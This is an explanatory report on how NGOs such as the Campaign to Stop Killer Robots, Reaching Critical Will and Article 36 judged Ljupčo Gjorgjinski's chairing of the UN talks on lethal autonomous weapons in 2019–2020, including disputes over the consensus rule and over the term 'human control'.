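# How civil society judged Ljupčo Gjorgjinski's chairing of the UN autonomous weapons talks, 2019–2020

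## What did Gjorgjinski chair, and who was judging it?

Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski is a diplomat from North Macedonia who chaired the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons in 2019 and again from late August 2020. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots". The states at the talks disagreed about whether the existing law of war could deal with these weapons or whether a new treaty was needed. Several organisations that attended as observers published their judgments of the proceedings, and most of these organisations were campaigning for a treaty.

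### The convention and its expert group

The talks took place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) lists five protocols, covering fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, was one possible outcome of the talks. The laser protocol was the obvious precedent because it is a pre-emptive ban. China suggested copying it in September 2020.

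The states bound by the CCW, its High Contracting Parties, meet once a year and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years. After three rounds of informal meetings on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2016, the Review Conference of December 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". This instruction was deliberately weak. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, their account of 2019 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explain that states kept the mandate broad because they still held very different views of the problem. The group's name is a little misleading, because every CCW state may take part, usually through its diplomats, and other states, international bodies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) may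 attend as observers.

The group decides by consensus. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) on that year's annual meeting has the standard wording: the group "shall conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". In practice, any participating state can block a text by objecting, even if all the others support it, which is why critics describe the rule as a veto for everybody. A state that dislikes a text can also let it pass by staying silent. The rule applies to procedure as well as substance. At the 2017 meeting, the chair, British ambassador Matthew Rowland, proposed a revised agenda after holding consultations, but states could not agree on it and used the old one.

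### What a chair could do

The group takes its rules of procedure from the CCW's larger conferences. Under an earlier version of those rules, the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), the presiding officer opens and closes meetings, decides who speaks, rules on points of order, and puts questions to the conference for decision. But any state may appeal against a ruling, and the presiding officer "remains under the authority of the Conference".

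A chair's larger influence comes from drafting. In the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), Gjorgjinski described proposing a new agenda item on the challenges that autonomous weapons might pose to international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, and writing questions for delegations to answer. His programme left out the usual general debate because delegations had asked for a more focused discussion. Before informal meetings in May and June, he circulated non-papers (drafts with no official standing) that set out possible conclusions.

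States could resist all of this. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) records a "strong proposal" on the opening morning of the first session to strike out his questions, on the grounds that they would reduce the time for substantive discussion. The questions still appeared in an annex to the group's report. Many delegations liked a plan to divide future work into legal, technological and military streams, but the group could not agree on the details and settled for giving each aspect some of its official days.

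The chair also could not call a vote or change the group's mandate. By 2019 the group was describing its goal as a "normative and operational framework". It never defined this phrase, which could mean a treaty, a political declaration or something less. Gjorgjinski and many states wanted the mandate to cover the "development" of this framework as well as its "clarification" and "consideration". Russia held that the group had no right to alter its own mandate. The group left the question to the High Contracting Parties, who added "development" to the mandate at their annual meeting that November. These annual meetings also choose the chair and set the number of days for the talks. They had given Gjorgjinski seven days for 2019, down from ten the year before, a cut that SIPRI attributes to Russian insistence.

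### The two terms

Gjorgjinski was a minister counsellor and his country's chargé d'affaires ad interim (acting head of a diplomatic mission) when the High Contracting Parties appointed him in November 2018. The chairs before and after him, Amandeep Singh Gill of India and Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, were both ambassadors. He had left the post by the time the group's 2019 report came before the annual meeting, and he presented the report by video, according to the United Nations' *Rapport final* (2019).

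| Date | Event | Chair of the GGE |
|---|---|---|
| 25–29 March 2019 | First formal session | Gjorgjinski |
| May and June 2019 | Informal meetings on draft conclusions | Gjorgjinski |
| 20–21 August 2019 | Second formal session | Gjorgjinski |
| 13–15 November 2019 | Annual meeting of CCW states; appointment of Kārkliņš for 2020 | Gjorgjinski (outgoing) |
| 22–26 June and 10–14 August 2020 | Planned sessions, neither held on these dates | Kārkliņš |
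| 27 August 2020 | Letter from the new chair | Gjorgjinski |
| 21–25 September 2020 | Formal session, partly online | Gjorgjinski |
| 2–6 November 2020 | Planned session, not held | Gjorgjinski |
| 19 April 2021 | Chair's summary of the 2020 work | Gjorgjinski |

In the 2019 sessions, all participating states accepted a report that included eleven non-binding guiding principles. Under these principles, for example, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use them. The group had agreed on ten of the principles in 2018, under Gill. The one added under Gjorgjinski is that "human–machine interaction" should ensure that any use of such weapons complies with international law.

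Kārkliņš, not Gjorgjinski, was the chair for most of 2020. He held the post for nearly eight months, through the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic, and never presided over a formal session. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Bruun's account of that year for SIPRI, reports that he instead invited states to explain in writing how they understood the guiding principles and applied them at home. He received 23 commentaries and working papers from 26 states, the Non-Aligned Movement and civil society groups. Kārkliņš then wrote a paper on their common points, including that humanitarian law applies, that the type and extent of human control need more work, and that the CCW remains the right place for the subject.

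This "commonalities" paper was Kārkliņš's work, and he presented it himself as former chair. The US delegation's opening statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), thanked Gjorgjinski "for stepping in" and credited Kārkliņš with the paper. Readers could still attribute it to Gjorgjinski by mistake, because Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an online archive of the talks, lists it as a "Paper by the Chair" dated 15 September 2020, almost three weeks after Gjorgjinski's letter as new chair. Criticism or praise of the text is therefore not a judgment of Gjorgjinski's drafting, although he chaired the session that discussed it.

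Distancing rules at that session allowed each delegation one person in the room, with others following online. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic talks re-convene* (2020) counted 56 states, against an average of 90 at the earlier meetings, and attributed the drop mainly to registration having opened only days before. Russia, which had wanted to postpone everything until delegates could meet in person, stayed away. The meeting took no decisions, as the Campaign had predicted in *Maintaining momentum during the pandemic* (2020). The November session did not take place, and the group ended the year without a report. Gjorgjinski's second term produced a summary under his own name, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as a working paper. He chaired twelve days of formal sessions across both terms, and only the first seven led to a text that states had agreed.

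### The assessors

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs, had 87 member organisations in 49 countries in 2018, according to its *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2018). It wanted a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before armies fielded them and secure "meaningful human control", meaning enough human understanding of and influence over each use of force. In September 2020 it called the launch of treaty negotiations "the only credible and logical outcome" of the talks and said that another forum should start them if the CCW could not do so by its Review Conference in December 2021. The talks ran by consensus, so no chair could deliver that outcome if even one state objected, and several did. The Campaign's own tally, reprinted in Wareham and Kantack's *Report on Activities* (2020), listed thirty countries calling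 for a ban in October 2019 (China only for a ban on use) and about a dozen opposing any new law.

Human Rights Watch, an international human rights organisation based in New York, coordinated the Campaign through its employee Mary Wareham. She delivered the Campaign's *Statement to the CCW GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2020) at the September 2020 session, and its heading identifies the speaker as "Human Rights Watch for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". Human Rights Watch also spoke in its own name, arguing in March 2019 that autonomous weapons would breach the Martens clause, a long-standing provision of humanitarian law that appeals to "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience".

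Article 36 is a small British NGO that works on weapons law and policy. It is named after the treaty article that requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. It introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate. It belonged to the Campaign and shared its aim of a binding treaty.

Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a feminist peace organisation and another member of the Campaign. It keeps the archive of statements and drafts mentioned above. During meetings it publishes the *CCW Report*, a newsletter that combines editorials with notes on what each delegation said.

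All four were NGOs and had no part in decisions. Under the 2006 draft rules, NGOs could attend public meetings and submit written contributions, but they could speak only if the presiding officer invited them and the meeting approved. An NGO therefore needed the chair's invitation to speak against him in a meeting.

Their verdicts are not independent. The UN's list of participants for the November 2019 annual meeting lists the Campaign, Human Rights Watch, Article 36 and WILPF separately, but the Campaign's own delegation list for that meeting includes staff of the other three. The groups also shared aims and evidence. Wareham and her Human Rights Watch colleague Jacqulyn Kantack wrote the Campaign's report on the meeting using notes taken by Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and her Harvard law students, and statements that Reaching Critical Will had posted online. So when all four groups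 agree that a session failed, their agreement is closer to one considered opinion than to four separate ones, and their disagreements are more informative.

SIPRI, a research institute that was not campaigning for a ban, provides a partial check on campaigners' accounts in its yearbook chapters, but its coverage is not fully independent of them. For what delegations said in 2019, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin repeatedly cite the *CCW Report*, and their account of frustration with Russia at a late-night session that August comes from one of its editorials. The UN's own documents are more reliable for dates, mandates and agreed wording, though they seldom record who blocked what.

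Unlike the others, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is not an NGO. States gave it a mandate in the Geneva Conventions to protect victims of war, and it acts as a guardian of humanitarian law. The 2006 draft rules admit its representatives under a separate provision so that the conference can draw on their expertise. The ICRC was not a member of the Campaign and did not join the call for a ban in 2019 or 2020. It urged states to agree limits on autonomy in weapons but left the legal form of those limits open. In the September 2020 session, as Bruun reports, it was among those proposing concrete measures of human control, such as limits on a weapon's tasks and targets and on where and for how long it may operate. Austria and Brazil, which wanted a ban, and the United States, which opposed a treaty, made similar suggestions. The ICRC did not recommend new binding rules, including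 a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, until May 2021, the month after Gjorgjinski's summary appeared.

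## How did they judge the chair and the texts he drafted?

The campaigners repeatedly thanked Gjorgjinski for his work but rejected the texts he drafted. They thanked him partly out of custom, since speakers at the UN usually thank the chair. The United States, which opposed a treaty, thanked him too. The main objection in 2019 was that his drafts did not recommend negotiating a treaty. Reaching Critical Will also accused him of treating some states better than others.

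### Thanks and objections in 2019

Gjorgjinski wrote five versions of his draft conclusions between 19 May and 21 August, then three drafts of the full report on 21 and 22 August, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Ray Acheson (2019), in *Preventing a march toward dystopia*, an editorial for Reaching Critical Will, called his earlier summaries of the discussion at the March session "perhaps as alarming as they are helpful". Acheson was alarmed by the positions that states had taken, such as one state's refusal to accept public conscience as a limit on weapons technology.

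On 28 June the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) told Gjorgjinski that it greatly appreciated his efforts to find common ground, but declined to comment on most of his six-page draft. Mary Wareham, speaking for the Campaign, explained that states could use weak measures to justify further investment in autonomous weapons. She discussed only the four paragraphs of recommendations and said that only paragraph 14 mattered. That paragraph proposed two more years of talks to "work towards developing a framework" and mentioned a "normative instrument". Wareham found it "incomprehensible" that the words "legally binding" were missing when so many states had asked for a treaty. She also asked why states should discuss best practices for weapons that, according to the CCW, did not yet exist, and what the proposed working groups would do without a clear goal. She did call the idea of a timeframe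 "admirable".

On 15 August, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) thanked the chair more specifically, recognising the effort of drafting something "that caters to the diversity of views" in the group. But it found the proposed measures "inadequate and insufficient" because they did not reflect the majority's wish for new law. Wareham thanked the chair again on 20 August, in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Options for the Way Forward* (2019), and again called the recommendations unambitious. *Be bolder to prevent a future of killer robots* (Wareham, 2019), published in Reaching Critical Will's newsletter that day, criticised the CCW as a whole for "aiming too low and going too slow". Several of these statements warned that states might negotiate a treaty elsewhere.

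The claim about the majority is roughly right, according to figures from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In September 2020 the Campaign counted more than 65 CCW states that had endorsed group statements calling for a legally binding instrument, and the convention had 125 parties. The majority was narrow and depended on blocs such as the Non-Aligned Movement. It was also not enough under the consensus rule, because Australia, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had all spoken against a treaty in March 2019.

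Gjorgjinski could still mention a treaty as one option among several, and he did so in the summary he issued under his own name that November. He wrote that "some" called for a treaty, "some" for a political declaration and "some" for better reviews of new weapons, while "some" held that no further legal measures were needed. The summary does not show which option had the most support, so the Campaign had reason to complain that his texts obscured the majority view.

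### A deliberately vague goal

The name of the goal changed from "normative instrument" in June to "normative framework" by 15 August and "normative and operational frameworks" by 20 August. Each time, the Campaign asked whether the phrase meant a treaty. Acheson (2019), in *This cannot be kicked down the road any further*, explained that the wording was deliberately vague so that each delegation could read its own aim into it. The US delegation objected to the wording because it was convinced that it could only mean a treaty.

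Gjorgjinski defended the phrase in his November summary as "a hard-won space for consensus among many policy options". He meant that states which disagreed about the outcome could at least agree to keep working on the substance. He suggested that the normative part could set boundaries on the acceptable types and degrees of autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, possibly through prohibitions. The operational part could collect best practices for keeping weapons within them. These suggestions went further than anything the group had agreed, and they left room for the rules that campaigners wanted.

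The Campaign accepted that "constructive ambiguity" might help diplomacy, but argued that it let states postpone the decision that mattered and would not satisfy a worried public. After the High Contracting Parties settled the mandate in November, the Campaign called the goal convoluted and ambiguous, as Reaching Critical Will (2019) reported. Maya Brehm (2019), in *Struggling for meaning at the CCW*, a commentary for Article 36, thought the mandate left room for initiatives "pointing in radically different directions". She used this ambiguity herself when she wrote that Article 36 would build support for "such a normative and operational framework", by which she meant binding legal rules.

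By September 2020 some opponents of a treaty had adopted the phrase too. Bruun reports that Australia, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States argued for a normative and operational framework instead of a treaty. In the same week, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said that a treaty was the normative framework the world needed. The United States had resisted the phrase a year earlier because it seemed to mean a treaty, and was now using it to describe an alternative to one. The phrase's ambiguity had allowed all the states to accept the mandate without bringing them closer to agreement on its purpose.

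### What happened to "human control"

The Campaign's other main objection was that the words "human control" were disappearing. It did not raise this about the June draft; at that point Wareham spoke of meaningful human control mainly as something a treaty should require. By 15 August she was saying that the phrase "is gradually being written out of the CCW lexicon" and replaced by weaker terms such as "human judgment", "human element" and "human machine interaction".

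The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an expert group that belonged to the Campaign, made the complaint more specific. At an informal session on 19 August, ICRAC (2019) thanked the chair for his draft but pointed out that it did not mention human control. It also asked him to "set a higher bar" by making a legally binding instrument the goal, and reminded him that the guiding principles were never meant to be the outcome of the talks.

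Gjorgjinski issued a new version that evening. According to Acheson, it gave the group the task of reaching common understandings of human control. The next day Wareham welcomed "the new reference to human control in paragraph 24(d)" but was still "deeply concerned" that the talks were playing the concept down. The chair had made the change within hours of ICRAC's complaint, though ICRAC was not alone in asking for it, because many states had long used the term.

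The reference was removed during the session. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control over weapons*, reported that the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected to every mention of human control, including in the new guiding principle. Acheson found the French position odd because France's armed forces minister had said that year that France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that escaped "any form of human control". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin attribute the removal to American insistence and note that Brazil and Costa Rica criticised it.

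The final report has no stand-alone reference to "human control". It does refer to "elements of control and judgement", under the broader heading of human–machine interaction, and one of the 2018 principles requires a "responsible chain of human command and control".

The choice of term mattered because each could imply different duties. The Campaign preferred "control" because it covered both a person's judgement and a person's actions. Australia and the United States replied that people understood "control" in different and even contradictory ways, and the United States preferred "human judgement", which was close to the wording of its own military directive. A commander can exercise judgement before launching a weapon but have no way to stop it afterwards. Some delegations told the group that many existing weapons worked like this, without real-time supervision. A strict requirement of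 control could therefore have affected those weapons.

In the early hours of 22 August, the US delegation said it was open to discussing human control in future. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Germany and others replied that they expected the subject to be a key focus the following year.

### The charge of bias

Acheson's editorial of 22 August contains the most direct criticism of Gjorgjinski's conduct. Acheson blamed the consensus rule first, but called bias "arguably even more insidious", and wrote that the chair tried harder to accommodate military powers than other states. Russia demanded changes to every paragraph of the draft conclusions and recommendations, and the edits were tracked on a screen. But when Ireland and South Africa asked why a passage on algorithmic bias had been removed although nobody had objected to it, their question was "dismissed without any interaction or consideration".

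Acheson also saw a bias towards Western states. Both human control and legal reviews of new weapons came under attack during the negotiations. The chair argued that weapon reviews had to stay in the text because they had a lot of support and states had discussed them at length. Acheson argued that human control had at least as much support, but it was removed from the text early and never restored, despite the efforts of Austria, South Africa and several Latin American states.

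The consensus rule explains much of this. Russia could block the report, so the chair had to deal with its amendments, and putting them on a screen at least let everyone see them. Russia had also stayed away from the informal consultations, so it raised its demands all at once in the formal session. A day earlier, Acheson had described Russia as "aggressively undermining the Chair's attempts to reach consensus". Ireland and South Africa could have blocked the report too, but states that want an outcome are less likely to threaten that, so a chair working under consensus can disappoint them with less risk. This gives an advantage to whichever state cares least about agreement, even if the chair has no preference of his own.

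The rule does not explain why he would leave a question unanswered. The evidence that he did is Acheson's eyewitness account, and Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin do not mention the exchange. The missing passage warned that biased data could "diminish, perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias". The adopted report kept only a general reference to possible bias in data sets. But Gjorgjinski put the fuller wording into his November summary, which did not need anyone's agreement, so he evidently did not oppose it himself. He also wrote that the group could not reach consensus on the points in that part of the summary. This is hard to reconcile with Acheson's statement that nobody had objected, unless a state had objected in private.

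Acheson was right that the chair's reason for keeping weapon reviews would also have justified keeping human control, but wide support did not decide the outcome. States bound by the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already had a legal duty to review new weapons, and the group had included that duty in its principles in 2018, so critics of the reviews had little to gain by continuing to oppose them. The United States did continue to oppose "human control". Acheson also wrote that the phrase never went back in, but the chair had included it in paragraph 24(d) three days before the editorial appeared.

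The evidence for a Western bias is weaker than the evidence for deference to military powers. In Acheson's example, Russia received the most attention, and Ireland and Austria were among the states that lost.

### Article 36 and the Red Cross on the substance

Other observers thought better of the 2019 report. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting* (2019) said the report reflected progress on substantive issues. The United States' *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the following year's session, said the report contained "significant conclusions" on humanitarian law.

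Richard Moyes of Article 36 examined the eleven guiding principles one at a time in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019). Ten of them dated from Gill's term, so most of Moyes's criticism does not concern Gjorgjinski's work. Moyes thought that the first principle, that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, added nothing because no state had argued otherwise, and that it could do harm by drawing attention away from human rights law, which governs the use of weapons outside armed conflict. He objected to the principle that states should consider using the technology to uphold the law, because it implied that armies already complied. He also criticised some allied NGOs for describing machines as unable to follow the rules on proportionality, which he said forgot that those rules bind people.

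Moyes judged the principle added in 2019 less harshly. He called it "a useful addition" because it connected human–machine interaction with compliance with the law and reflected how both the weapon and its surroundings affect how much human involvement is necessary. But the principle did not specify what the interaction should consist of, and "operational context" could mean the circumstances of a particular attack or something as broad as use at sea. He concluded that it was useful "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere".

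The ICRC focused on what that work would involve. In its "human-centred approach", which the Campaign endorsed in August 2019, it first considered what people must be able to do when they use force, and then what the machine could do. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows that the ICRC spoke about the draft conclusions on 20 and 21 August.

An ICRC working paper dated 20 August 2019 said that a person supervising a weapon already in operation needs enough time to intervene and a means, such as a communication link, of taking back control or switching the weapon off. Even then, supervision is not a complete answer, because people tend to trust automated systems too readily, they may not know enough about what is happening around the weapon, and the machine can distance them morally from its effects. The phrase "human–machine interaction"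 left much of this detail open.

### The September 2020 session

A year later, human control was again central to the talks. In its statement on the opening day, 21 September 2020 (the heading gives the year as 2019), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots praised Kārkliņš's "commonalities" paper. The Campaign also noted that almost all the written submissions drew attention to the principle on human–machine interaction, and called the wish to retain meaningful human control "a solid basis for collective action". That principle, the only one added under Gjorgjinski, had therefore been of some use to the Campaign, which still considered the principles as a whole insufficient.

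Article 36 was more positive about the session than about the principles. In its 2020 paper *Building towards a common solution*, Elizabeth Minor thanked the chair for circulating a non-paper and welcomed its recognition that the main task was to work out the elements of human control. She drew three rules from what states had said. The first two would ban weapons that use sensors to target people and weapons whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict or understand. The third would require meaningful human control over all other systems that apply force by matching sensor data to a target profile. She warned against relying on "merely imagined technical fixes". She also suggested that like-minded states make joint submissions, even if the whole group did not agree with them.

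The Campaign reported that "almost all states agreed about the need to preserve meaningful human control". *Areas of Alignment*, a later analysis of the statements by Human Rights Watch (2021) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, supports a more modest claim. Of the 46 states that spoke, at least 30 used the term "human control", as did the Arab Group. At least 16 of the 30 referred to "meaningful human control" as a term that they or others embraced. Most of the rest accepted some human role but described it differently. Bruun notes that the United Kingdom and the United States preferred "human–machine teaming". Russia was absent and later denied that the meeting had official status.

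*Areas of Alignment* found agreement on several details. At least 13 states objected to using autonomous weapons against people, and at least 12 said that users must be able to understand how a weapon works. The ICRC supported both points. Human Rights Watch concluded that most CCW states agreed that a treaty was needed, and that the proposals resembled its own, with bans on some weapons and rules for the others.

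Some of this agreement depends on interpretation. The analysis treats a call for meaningful human control as a call to ban weapons that lack it, and counts some states as implicit supporters of a legal obligation. But a state could want human control and believe existing law already required it, as Italy's statement that control is "fundamental" to lawful use might suggest.

Human Rights Watch also relied on the summary that Gjorgjinski issued in April 2021. It quoted his reference to "an emerging consensus" that weapons beyond human control could not be used lawfully, while acknowledging that he took no position on a ban. Some of the other passages it quoted had already appeared in his 2019 summary. The statement that force "must reflect human agency and human intention" is worded identically in both, and a passage on limiting how long and how far a weapon may operate has only small changes.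 These passages show that he thought the points still held, but they are weak evidence that states had moved closer together in 2020.

Even so, Human Rights Watch gave the talks more credit than campaigners usually did. It saw "the effectiveness of the process" in the number of written submissions that groups of states made in June 2021. Minor had proposed this kind of cooperation at the September session.

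## Why did they blame the consensus rule and the slow pace?

The campaigners argued that most states wanted new law, or at least a requirement of human control, and that only a few objected. Because the group worked by consensus, those few could strike out whatever they disliked and limit the time for discussing it. As a result, the texts shrank, and each round ended with a decision to hold more talks. The Campaign had already made this argument in *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018), a press release it issued before Gjorgjinski chaired any sessions.

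They objected both to the rule itself and to how states used it. Acheson wrote that consensus had "come to mean unanimity", so that governments no longer let through texts they merely disliked. Marta Kosmyna, speaking for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at the UN General Assembly in October 2019, accused a few states of abusing "a concept of 'consensus'" to hold back the majority.

### How large was the majority?

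Acheson (2019) reported in *It's time to exercise human control over the CCW* that 28 states supported a complete ban in March 2019. Jordan joined them in August and Namibia in October, bringing the total to thirty. Wareham and Kantack reprinted the Campaign's list, which dates each state's call. They mentioned collective appeals by African states and the Non-Aligned Movement separately, and invited members of those blocs to make national statements too. The thirty therefore excludes states that had supported new law only through a bloc.

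China has an asterisk on the list because it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production. *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*, in the Indian journal Seminar, called China's declared position "equivocal, at best". The Campaign's *Defending multilateralism in 2019* (2019) said that China "played both sides", asking for a treaty while declining to admit how far it had advanced in pursuing such weapons.

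The Campaign counted "approximately a dozen" states that opposed negotiating new law, but named only eight: Australia, France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. They did not all want the same thing. France had joined Germany in proposing a political declaration, whereas Acheson reported in March that Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States had objected to every option, including a declaration.

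The thirty states that supported a ban would have been less than a quarter of the convention's 125 parties even if all of them had been parties, and at least two, Egypt and Ghana, were not. The consensus rule therefore did not override a majority in favour of a ban. The Campaign counted a narrow majority of parties behind group calls for a legally binding instrument, and more than 80 countries that accepted the need for some form of human control by the end of 2019, but these aims were broader than a ban. The complaint about consensus is strongest on human control, where Japan had written of "an effective consensus" and Acheson could identify only Australia and Russia as clear dissenters in March.

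### Lost days and late nights

None of the 88 states at the November 2018 annual meeting objected to continuing the talks. The Campaign blamed Russia alone for the cut from ten days to seven, which it called "pitiful" and too few for the CCW to remain credible. The group can't meet until states agree on a number of days, so the state that wants the fewest has an advantage.

Gjorgjinski made up the difference with three days of informal sessions, so the group still met for ten days, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin point out. But Russia refused to take part in the informal sessions, and nothing discussed there could bind it.

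The first formal session opened on 25 March 2019 with a dispute about the timetable. Acheson reports that Russia delayed the start by 45 minutes because it thought the programme gave too much time to human control. Gjorgjinski had consulted delegations on the programme beforehand, and several spoke in its favour. He eventually shortened the time for the human element, and the discussion began. Acheson compared the episode to the Conference on Disarmament, another consensus forum in Geneva, where states had learned over two decades of stalemate that they could prevent a discussion by refusing to adopt a programme of work.

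In August, Russia brought a long list of amendments to the draft conclusions. By Acheson's account, it tried to delete references to ethics, morality and human control, and objected to mentioning any international law except humanitarian law. It also wanted the text to concern specific weapon systems instead of "emerging technologies", the term the group had used for years. Other states had to spend the two formal days defending language they had already agreed. The session ended at 03:08 on 22 August with a report that omitted human control as a separate term. According to Acheson, an outline of topics for the legal, technological and military work had also been removed on the Tuesday night.

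The draft had proposed fifteen days of meetings in 2020 and fifteen in 2021. The group could not settle the number and left it to the annual meeting in November, where states agreed on ten days in 2020 and, tentatively, ten to twenty in 2021. Speaking for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Wareham told the meeting that two weeks a year was "completely insufficient".

Delegates negotiated that meeting's final report behind closed doors, in small rooms without interpreters. Acheson (2019), in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?*, called the decision to meet privately unprecedented and noted that several governments had objected to it. The Campaign accused Russia of a "dedicated effort" to exclude it from key sessions. The UN had also limited negotiating time through austerity measures meant to prevent late-night talks, and the meeting ended with actual alarm bells ringing, as the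 Campaign recounted in *Alarm bells ring on killer robots* (2019).

Russia did not get everything it wanted that November. The goal of a normative framework survived Russian opposition, although Kosmyna had doubted a month earlier that it could. Russia and the United States still opposed any legally binding or political measures.

### The procedural disputes of 2020

The pandemic prevented the sessions planned for June and August 2020. Most states, including France and the United States, were willing to continue online or in a hybrid format. Bruun records that Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela joined Russia in criticising this, citing unequal access to technology and time differences. Pakistan had been the first state on the Campaign's list to call for a ban, and Venezuela was also on the list, so states that opposed online meetings were not necessarily trying to obstruct a treaty.

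Russia went further than the others and stayed away from the September session. *An Enduring Impasse on Autonomous Weapons*, published on the legal commentary site Just Security, found no public explanation for Russia's absence. A Chilean delegate compared Russia to a bear that should have been at the meeting. Some states may have feared that Russia would leave the talks for good or try to end them.

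Russia later objected to the hybrid format and insisted in an April 2021 paper that the September 2020 meeting had "no official status". According to Human Rights Watch, disagreement over the meeting's status contributed to the last-minute postponement of the November 2020 meetings. *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a page in Reaching Critical Will's online archive, attributes the postponement of the expert session to COVID-19 alone. *Global and regional instruments for conventional arms control*, a SIPRI survey by Davis, gives the same reason for the postponement of all four CCW meetings due that month, including those on mines and explosive remnants of war.

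These explanations are compatible. Health restrictions ruled out an ordinary meeting in Geneva, and Russia's objection kept states from repeating the hybrid format they had used in September. They settled the 2021 dates and appointments in writing, but not until April of that year, and scheduled the next formal session for August. Bruun concluded that in 2020 states had largely discussed formalities instead of weapons, and that some states, "Russia in particular", may have exploited this deliberately.

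### The case against new rules

The objecting states also had arguments on the substance. In *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019), its working paper for the March 2019 session, Russia argued that existing law already restricted these weapons and did not need adapting. Commanders still had to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever technology they used. Russia also expected autonomy to reduce mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state. It called human control "an important limiting factor" and said that an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene and deactivate a weapon. But it wanted each state to decide for itself what form control should take, so it could endorse the idea and still resist a common standard.

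The United States thought it would be counterproductive to choose the form of an outcome before states had worked through the substance. In *Possible options for addressing the humanitarian and international security challenges* (2020), it also warned against writing rules that new technology would make obsolete. According to Just Security, its examples of humanitarian benefits included munitions that destroy themselves after a set time and software that helps commanders recognise civilians. The United Kingdom argued in March 2019 that autonomous weapons could be more precise in cities and use less explosive force.

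Campaigners had answers to these points. Human Rights Watch argued in 2021 that a treaty governing the use of force, rather than particular machines, would not need to anticipate every technology. At a Campaign event in March 2019, the technology worker Liz O'Sullivan said that autonomous weapons would act too fast for people to predict their decisions or respond in time. Neither side could settle whether autonomy would save civilians overall, because that depended on weapons and conditions that did not yet exist. Some of the American examples are irrelevant, because a munition can destroy itself on a timer without choosing whom to attack.

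The dispute about definitions was more than a delaying tactic, because it affected which weapons a treaty would cover. Russia wanted to discuss only fully autonomous systems "other than ordnance" that work without any operator involvement. This would probably have excluded loitering munitions, which can circle for hours before striking a target they detect themselves. Just Security counted some of these among the autonomous weapons already in use.

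Acheson reported that most participants thought negotiations could begin without an agreed definition. Russia and South Korea wanted to discuss the difference between anti-personnel and anti-materiel weapons, but Acheson dismissed their proposal as a distraction. There was good reason to do so, since a machine built to destroy objects can still kill people. But the distinction was relevant to the design of a treaty, even if Russia raised it to use up time. Campaigners later relied on a similar distinction when they proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people.

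In defence of the consensus rule, the Russian Federation (2024) later argued that it allowed the CCW to balance humanitarian concerns against national security. States with advanced militaries may also be more willing to discuss limits on their weapons if nobody can outvote them. A treaty without those states would leave many of the weapons outside its rules.

### Which explanation fits best?

The COVID-19 pandemic is the weakest explanation. It reduced the group's meeting time in 2020 but did not create the deadlock. The cut in days, the March delay and the August night session all came before it, and the blocking continued when delegates could meet again. In December 2021, UNA-UK, the British association that supports the United Nations, reported that a small group including India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had used the consensus rule to block progress towards regulation.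 Reaching Critical Will reported in *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia's objections to civil society* (2024) that states held their annual meeting informally in November 2024 because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if they restricted observers.

The group did not recommend a treaty because states disagreed on the substance. A vote in 2019 might not have produced one either, since Just Security described a considerable middle group that wanted more detailed discussions but was not yet pressing for new law. States have also agreed on new rules by consensus before, adding protocols to the same convention on blinding lasers in 1995 and on explosive remnants of war in 2003.

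But disagreement about a treaty cannot explain the loss of meeting days, because states on both sides wanted the talks to continue. Majority voting would almost certainly have kept ten days in 2018. It would probably also have kept "human control" in the 2019 report, because so many states used the term. Consensus held up other subjects too. In November 2019, Acheson noted that states could not put incendiary weapons back on the agenda, even though only two countries publicly opposed it. Consensus therefore let a few objectors control the timetable and the wording, but the lack of a treaty also reflected a wider division among states.

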